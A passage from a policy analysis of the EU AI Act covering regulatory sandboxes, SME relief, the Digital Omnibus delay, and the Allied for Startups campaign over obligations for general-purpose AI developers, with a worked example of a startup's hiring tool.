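| Harmonised rules | Common rules set by the Commission |
| Presumption of conformity | None, but authorities and notified bodies must take sandbox reports "positively into account" |

WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) confirms that each member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox. Notified bodies must use sandbox reports to speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent", the closest the Act comes to a fast track for certification. Firms that follow their sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith are also exempt from administrative fines under the Act for infringements in the sandbox. When the institutions reached their deal, Allied for Startups (2023) applauded its promotion of sandboxes.

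The four-week idea has a closer parallel in the rules on real-world tests outside sandboxes. A provider of an Annex III system must submit a test plan, and if the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved where national law permits this. This approval allows the provider to test the system, with safeguards for the people involved, but not to sell it.

Small firms gained other relief. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 62 Measures for Providers and Deployers, in Particular SMEs, Including Start-Ups* reproduces the rule that gives SMEs with an office or branch in the EU priority access to sandboxes. Other provisions reduce their assessment fees and let them use a simplified form for technical documentation. Article 63 lets microenterprises meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way, which is less relief than the Council had offered.

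Article 99 also limits fines for SMEs. For most breaches by a larger company, the maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a startup with a turnover of €1 million faces at most €30,000. AFS had not asked for this in the 2022 priorities post or the June 2023 letter.

### Whether sandboxes help, and whom

It is unclear how many AI sandboxes now operate under the Act. There is more experience with sandboxes in finance, and Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, counted financial technology sandboxes in 19 member states in 2024. Ahern found little empirical research on their effects. Some studies link them to higher investment. In one, cited in the Commission's impact assessment, firms that entered a financial sandbox raised 15 per cent more capital on average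 over the next two years. However, regulators choose the participants, so part of the increase may reflect the quality of the firms they picked. Policymakers have reported mixed results on whether sandboxes increase competition.

Each sandbox participant also requires a lot of staff time. Ahern notes that innovation hubs and other support may reach many more small firms, and sooner. A sandbox in every member state could therefore satisfy AFS's request even if most startups never entered one. Firms may also not want to enter, because they worry about confidentiality and a sandbox cannot relax the rules or provide a presumption of conformity. On this last point, Ahern's analysis supports AFS's view of what would attract startups.

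The same features can weaken protection. An authority that has spent months helping a firm may be reluctant to find fault with its product, especially if the government wants the sandbox to attract business. Ahern warns that differences between national sandboxes could encourage firms to shop around for the most favourable one. A presumption of conformity would have made this worse, because one lenient authority's judgement would have carried weight across the EU. It could also have falsely reassured people about a system that worked well in a small trial but failed among a wider population.

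The Commission's impact assessment argued against exempting SMEs because a small software company can affect millions of people. A job applicant rejected by a faulty program suffers the same loss whether the program's maker has eight staff or 8,000. This reasoning is a stronger objection to shorter or weaker checks than to free advice, simpler forms or more assessors, which can save a startup money without lowering the standard its product must meet.

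### The Digital Omnibus

Under the Act as adopted, the high-risk duties were to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The duties would start to apply once standards and other support were ready, or on fixed dates at the latest.

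Allied for Startups welcomed the package in *AFS' Position on the Digital and AI Omnibus Proposals* but asked for "clear, fixed timelines", arguing that "startups cannot be expected to comply with requirements that do not yet exist". It also wanted explicit recognition of fast-growing startups and scale-ups, which size-based definitions can overlook, and a clear legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The paper did not mention sandboxes or repeat the four-week demand.

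The AI part of the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reported that month that it postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, so AFS got fixed dates. The Commission had also proposed extending some SME relief to small mid-caps, the next size of company up, but this still defines firms by size and not by how fast they grow.

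The Commission's proposal also addressed some of AFS's earlier concerns. It would have let all SMEs, not just microenterprises, use simplified quality management, widened real-world testing, and created an EU-level sandbox from 2028. A common sandbox could reduce the differences between national schemes that AFS had complained about in June 2023.

For the startup that ranks job applicants, the delay postpones the cost of a quality management system by 16 months. It also gives standards bodies time to finish their work, but it does not set a time limit for any future assessment. Job applicants must wait 16 months longer before the software that ranks them must meet the Act's requirements on data and human oversight.

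## The campaign to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act

A startup that sells software for ranking job applicants may use an AI model it didn't train, either a free one it downloaded or one it pays a larger firm to access. The Commission proposal placed the high-risk duties on the startup and few, if any, on the model's developer. From June 2022, AFS campaigned to keep this division of duties.

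### How general-purpose AI entered the text

The proposal based a firm's duties on its system's intended purpose. A language model that can mark exams, write advertisements and translate recipes has no single intended purpose, so it is hard to place in one of the law's risk tiers, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter explain in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024). According to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk*, the proposal effectively exempted developers of such models from several requirements.

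Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, made the exclusion explicit. Its draft, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), stated that a general-purpose system has no intended purpose and that selling one does not in itself trigger any duties. Under a new Article 52a, a firm that put such a system to a regulated use, or built it into a product with a regulated use, would become the provider and take on the duties.

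France reversed this in May 2022. Its draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c to divide duties more fairly between model developers and the firms that build on their work. A developer whose system "may be used" for a high-risk purpose would have to meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, instructions for use, accuracy and cybersecurity. It would check its own compliance and would have to give other firms the information they needed to comply. The draft exempted SMEs from all these obligations.

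The Czech Republic kept the structure but postponed the duties. The Council of the EU's general approach, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), left the Commission to adapt the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI through implementing acts, detailed rules that national governments vote on. It would have 18 months from the law's entry into force to adopt them, and would first have to carry out an impact assessment and a consultation.

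### What AFS argued

AFS set out its case in three blog posts. The first, Allied for Startups' *Open Source* (2022), appeared on 28 June, 11 days after France had presented its full draft. In it, AFS argued that general-purpose AI is "per se, not low or high risk", because the risk comes from the use. It also argued that startups rely on open-source software, which anyone may use and adapt for free, because they have few AI experts and little money, and that regulation could discourage its developers. Finally, it argued that startups often end up selling a product they had not planned, so a model classed as high-risk for one use might face the same compliance barrier in its harmless uses. AFS asked lawmakers to return to the Commission proposal.

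On 2 December, Allied for Startups also argued that heavy duties on "initial" providers, which develop general-purpose systems, would keep new firms out of that market and leave other startups with fewer systems to choose from. The group found it unclear whether a "subsequent" provider, which modifies someone else's system, would have the same duties as the original developer.

By 17 January 2023, Allied for Startups was addressing the Parliament and had stopped asking for general-purpose AI to stay out of the law. It asked instead that any rules follow the risk-based approach, reflect startups' finances and technical means, and divide responsibilities fairly. It wrote that the rules were designed with Big Tech's large models in mind but also covered many European startups, citing the December 2022 survey, in which 45 per cent of startups called their product general-purpose.

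The supply argument is plausible, since a fixed compliance cost is a bigger burden for a small developer than for Google. But AFS did not estimate the cost or say how many European startups were developing such models and how many only used them. Developers and users can have opposite interests, because a duty that burdens a developer may give its customers information they need.

### "Regardless of the risk posed"

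In the December post, Allied for Startups wrote that the Czech text required all general-purpose AI to comply with most of the Act's requirements "regardless of the risk posed and specific use case". This is partly right, because Article 4b depended on what a system could be used for, not on what customers did with it. Almost any capable language model can rank job applicants, so a developer could still have had duties even if all its customers used its model only to write advertisements.

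However, AFS left out three limits in the Council of the EU text:

- **Adaptation:** The requirements would apply only after the Commission had adjusted them to the technology and the market.
- **Opt-out:** Under Article 4c, a developer had no duties under Article 4b if it excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it failed if the developer had sufficient reason to think that customers might misuse the system. A developer that learned of misuse had to take proportionate steps to stop it.
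- **SME exemption:** Article 55a(3) exempted SMEs from Article 4b, provided that they had no partner or linked enterprises.

The SME exemption matters most, because AFS mainly warned that startups would be unable to enter the market as developers. Under the text AFS was criticising, most startups would have had no duties under Article 4b. AFS did not mention the exemption in December or in January, when it used the 45 per cent figure to show how many startups the rules would affect.

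AFS could have argued more narrowly for widening or defending the SME exemption, but it did neither in its posts. A startup in which a carmaker held 30 per cent would have lost the exemption because the carmaker would have counted as a partner enterprise. In EU law, this is broadly another firm with a stake of at least 25 per cent, although venture capital companies usually do not count. A startup that grew beyond the SME limits would also have lost the exemption. The exemption also needed defending because the Parliament had not agreed to it.

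Tech Monitor quoted Adam Leon Smith, a UK industry representative in the EU's AI standards work, who called the opt-out a "get-out clause" that would require "an extra line or two" of documentation from an open-source developer. That is too optimistic for a developer with reason to expect misuse, who could not rely on the opt-out. A developer also cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

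The opt-out could also have hurt startups that use other firms' models. If developers excluded every high-risk use to avoid the duties, a startup making hiring software would have fewer models to build on. AFS raised a similar concern, warning that developers might stop startups from adapting their systems because of possible high-risk uses. The employers' federation BusinessEurope warned that Europe could be "cut off" from systems that use general-purpose AI in high-risk areas. This objection to the Czech text was stronger than the claim that it ignored risk.

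Bitkom, a German digital industry association whose members include more than 500 startups and nearly all the global technology companies, also opposed including general-purpose AI, but its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022) made a more detailed case. It described the implementing acts accurately, objected to leaving such an important decision to the Commission, and proposed new wording for Articles 4a to 4c. One amendment would have let a developer permit a particular high-risk use if the customer agreed in writing to take over the duties and the developer supplied the necessary information. This would have kept models available for hiring software, though a small customer might have had little choice about the terms.

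### The joint statement led by BSA

Much of the December post's wording had appeared two months earlier. On 27 September 2022, BSA (2022) released a statement in which ten associations urged the EU institutions to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI. AFS's closing appeal contains 30 consecutive words from the statement's closing appeal, including "a balanced allocation of responsibilities for the AI value chain". AFS also used the statement's phrase about the "multitude of often low-risk use cases" for such systems, which Bordelon (2022) quotes in *Tech Lobby Urges EU to Avoid Regs on "General AI"*.

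BSA's press release does not name the ten associations, but Schyns reports that AFS signed the statement. If so, AFS was repeating language it had already endorsed, which is common in joint campaigns. The overlap makes the post weaker evidence of what startups had told AFS, but it does not show who wrote the statement or whether AFS's sponsors, the subject of the dispute over its independence, were involved. The post's passages on "initial" and "subsequent" providers, which deal with startups' own position, have no counterpart in BSA's press release.

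The statement also gave an example that AFS's posts lacked. In Tech Monitor's description, a developer makes a system that extracts information from documents such as university transcripts and government forms, and customers adapt it to their needs. The developer would have to assess the risks of many sectors before knowing who its customers were. It would also have to monitor the system in use, which could conflict with data protection law if customers processed personal data.

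Nobody can fully test a system for a use that does not yet exist. But the developer can measure how often the system misreads handwriting or foreign names and pass on the results. Those errors could affect both university applicants and benefits claimants.

### The case for duties on developers

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* also argued on behalf of small firms but reached the opposite conclusion from AFS. The alliance, which represents a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized technology companies, argued that most small firms will never train a cutting-edge model. A handful of companies can afford to, while hundreds of small ones pay for access. If the law exempted the developers, the small firms would have to meet the high-risk requirements for technology they had not built and could not inspect.

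Going through the requirements one by one, the alliance argued that a small firm has no access to the model's training data and so cannot check the data's quality. The firm also cannot write complete technical documentation or build accuracy and robustness into the model. It cannot guarantee that the developer managed risks and quality properly, so it depends on the developer's good faith. The alliance wanted developers of the most advanced models to make them meet EU requirements as far as possible before selling them.

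It is also far cheaper for a model's developer to run a test once than for every firm that builds on the model to repeat it. If the test costs €100,000 and 200 firms build on the model, the developer may pass the cost on, but each firm would then pay only about €500. The saving applies only to tests that do not depend on how the model is used, and the alliance did not say which tests those were.

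Researchers made a different case in an April 2023 policy brief led by Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute. They argued that general-purpose models carry their own risks, which spread to many products and which the makers of those products cannot effectively reduce. Developers choose the training data and the design, so the researchers wanted the law to hold them responsible for those choices. Otherwise, a developer could profit from a product without being responsible for it. They also opposed letting developers avoid responsibility through a standard legal disclaimer, which is close to what Article 4c allowed.

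AFS claimed that general-purpose AI is neither high-risk nor low-risk in itself. It was right that the harm depends on the use. A model that associates nursing with women does little damage in a recipe app and a lot in recruitment, but the fault is in the model in both cases. Gstrein and colleagues also describe risks that do not depend on a startup's chosen use, such as criminals using a model to write phishing messages. A law based only on intended use would miss these risks, because no provider sells a model for phishing.

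The researchers were less certain about how to test models. They warned against narrow evaluations that could become a box-ticking exercise, since testing methods were still disputed. AFS and its allies could fairly reply that lawmakers were proposing duties before anyone knew how to fulfil them. The Czech text dealt with this partly by postponing the details.

### A hiring tool built on another firm's model

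Suppose a startup with eight staff uses a large developer's language model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool gives lower scores to people who have taken career breaks, most of whom are women. The startup has similar duties under each version of the law, but the help it can expect varies greatly.

| Rules | Model developer | Startup |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenian draft, similar in effect to what AFS wanted | No duties for the model itself | All high-risk duties |
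| Council's general approach, hiring permitted | Adapted high-risk requirements, self-assessment, information for the startup | High-risk duties, with the developer's help |
| Council's general approach, high-risk uses excluded | No duties under Article 4b, but must act against misuse | Needs another model |
| Final Act | Documentation, information for the startup, copyright policy, summary of training data | High-risk duties, with information from the developer |

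Under the Slovenian draft, the startup could find the problem by comparing scores for similar CVs with and without a career break. It could then change its instructions to the model or remove employment dates from the CVs. But if the bias came from the training data, only the developer could examine the cause. The developer would have to share its findings only if a contract required it, and a firm with eight staff is in a poor position to demand such a contract.

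Under the general approach, the developer would have had to examine its data and cooperate with the startup. The startup would still have had to test the finished tool, because the developer could not know how the tool would weigh education against experience. If the developer was also an SME, however, the SME exemption would have removed all its duties, including the duty to cooperate, which would have protected startups that built models but hurt those that used them.

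### The protests of 2023 and the final Act

In June 2023 the Parliament adopted its position, which included rules for foundation models, the large models on which developers base many other systems. In its October statement *The AI Act is an opportunity to provide regulatory stability for startups*, Allied for Startups (AFS) went back to opposing such rules altogether. It repeated its arguments about risk and entry barriers and added one about copyright. The Parliament wanted developers of generative AI to publish a detailed summary of their copyrighted training data. AFS called this requirement unworkable and said it duplicated existing copyright law. The duplication was at most partial, because a duty to disclose which works a developer used is different from a rule on whether it may use them.

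General-purpose AI was among the most disputed subjects in the final negotiations, which ended on 8 December after a 36-hour session, according to Gstrein and colleagues. Two days later, in Allied for Startups' *Startups concerned about last-minute requirements on GPAI models agreed in AI trilogues* (2023), Inés Moreno-Alonso complained of "last-minute obligations" that would raise startups' costs. The group had opposed the idea of such obligations for almost 18 months, although the exact duties were new.

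The Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. A developer must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the model's training data and give firms that build on the model information that, according to the European Commission, should allow them to meet their own duties. Developers of models that pose systemic, or large-scale, risks have further duties, including testing, risk reduction and incident reporting. As Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* shows, the Act presumes that a model is powerful enough for this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

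AFS lost on its main demand, though the duties for most models are lighter than the high-risk requirements the Council had wanted to adapt. Developers of open-source models also received a partial exemption, a draft of which appeared in the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). If they publish the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and information about its design and use, they need not provide the technical documentation or the information for other firms, unless the model poses systemic risks. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory.

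The Act has no general exemption for SMEs that develop models. A small developer must document its model, which the Council text AFS attacked in December 2022 would not have required. How many startups this affects depends on what counts as a general-purpose model. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, Commission guidelines set the threshold at more than 10^23 calculations in training, for models that can generate language. If a rented chip performs 400 trillion calculations a second and costs €2 an hour, reaching that threshold costs about €140,000. A well-funded startup could afford this, so AFS was right that the rules could cover more than Big Tech. But many startups in the survey may have called their product general-purpose when they had only built on another firm's model, and that would not make them model providers.

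In 2025 AFS turned to how the rules would work in practice. Its *Industry Joint Statement on the Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI*, whose 15 signatories also included Bitkom, concerned a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply. The signatories called the draft "a step in the right direction" but too complex. They asked for simpler duties and for legal clarity for companies that modify models, the question AFS had raised in December 2022.

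The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 largely settled that question. As a rule of thumb, a firm that modifies a model becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and its duties then cover only the modification. The startup with eight staff could adapt a large model to read CVs without coming near that limit, but it would still be the provider of a high-risk hiring tool.
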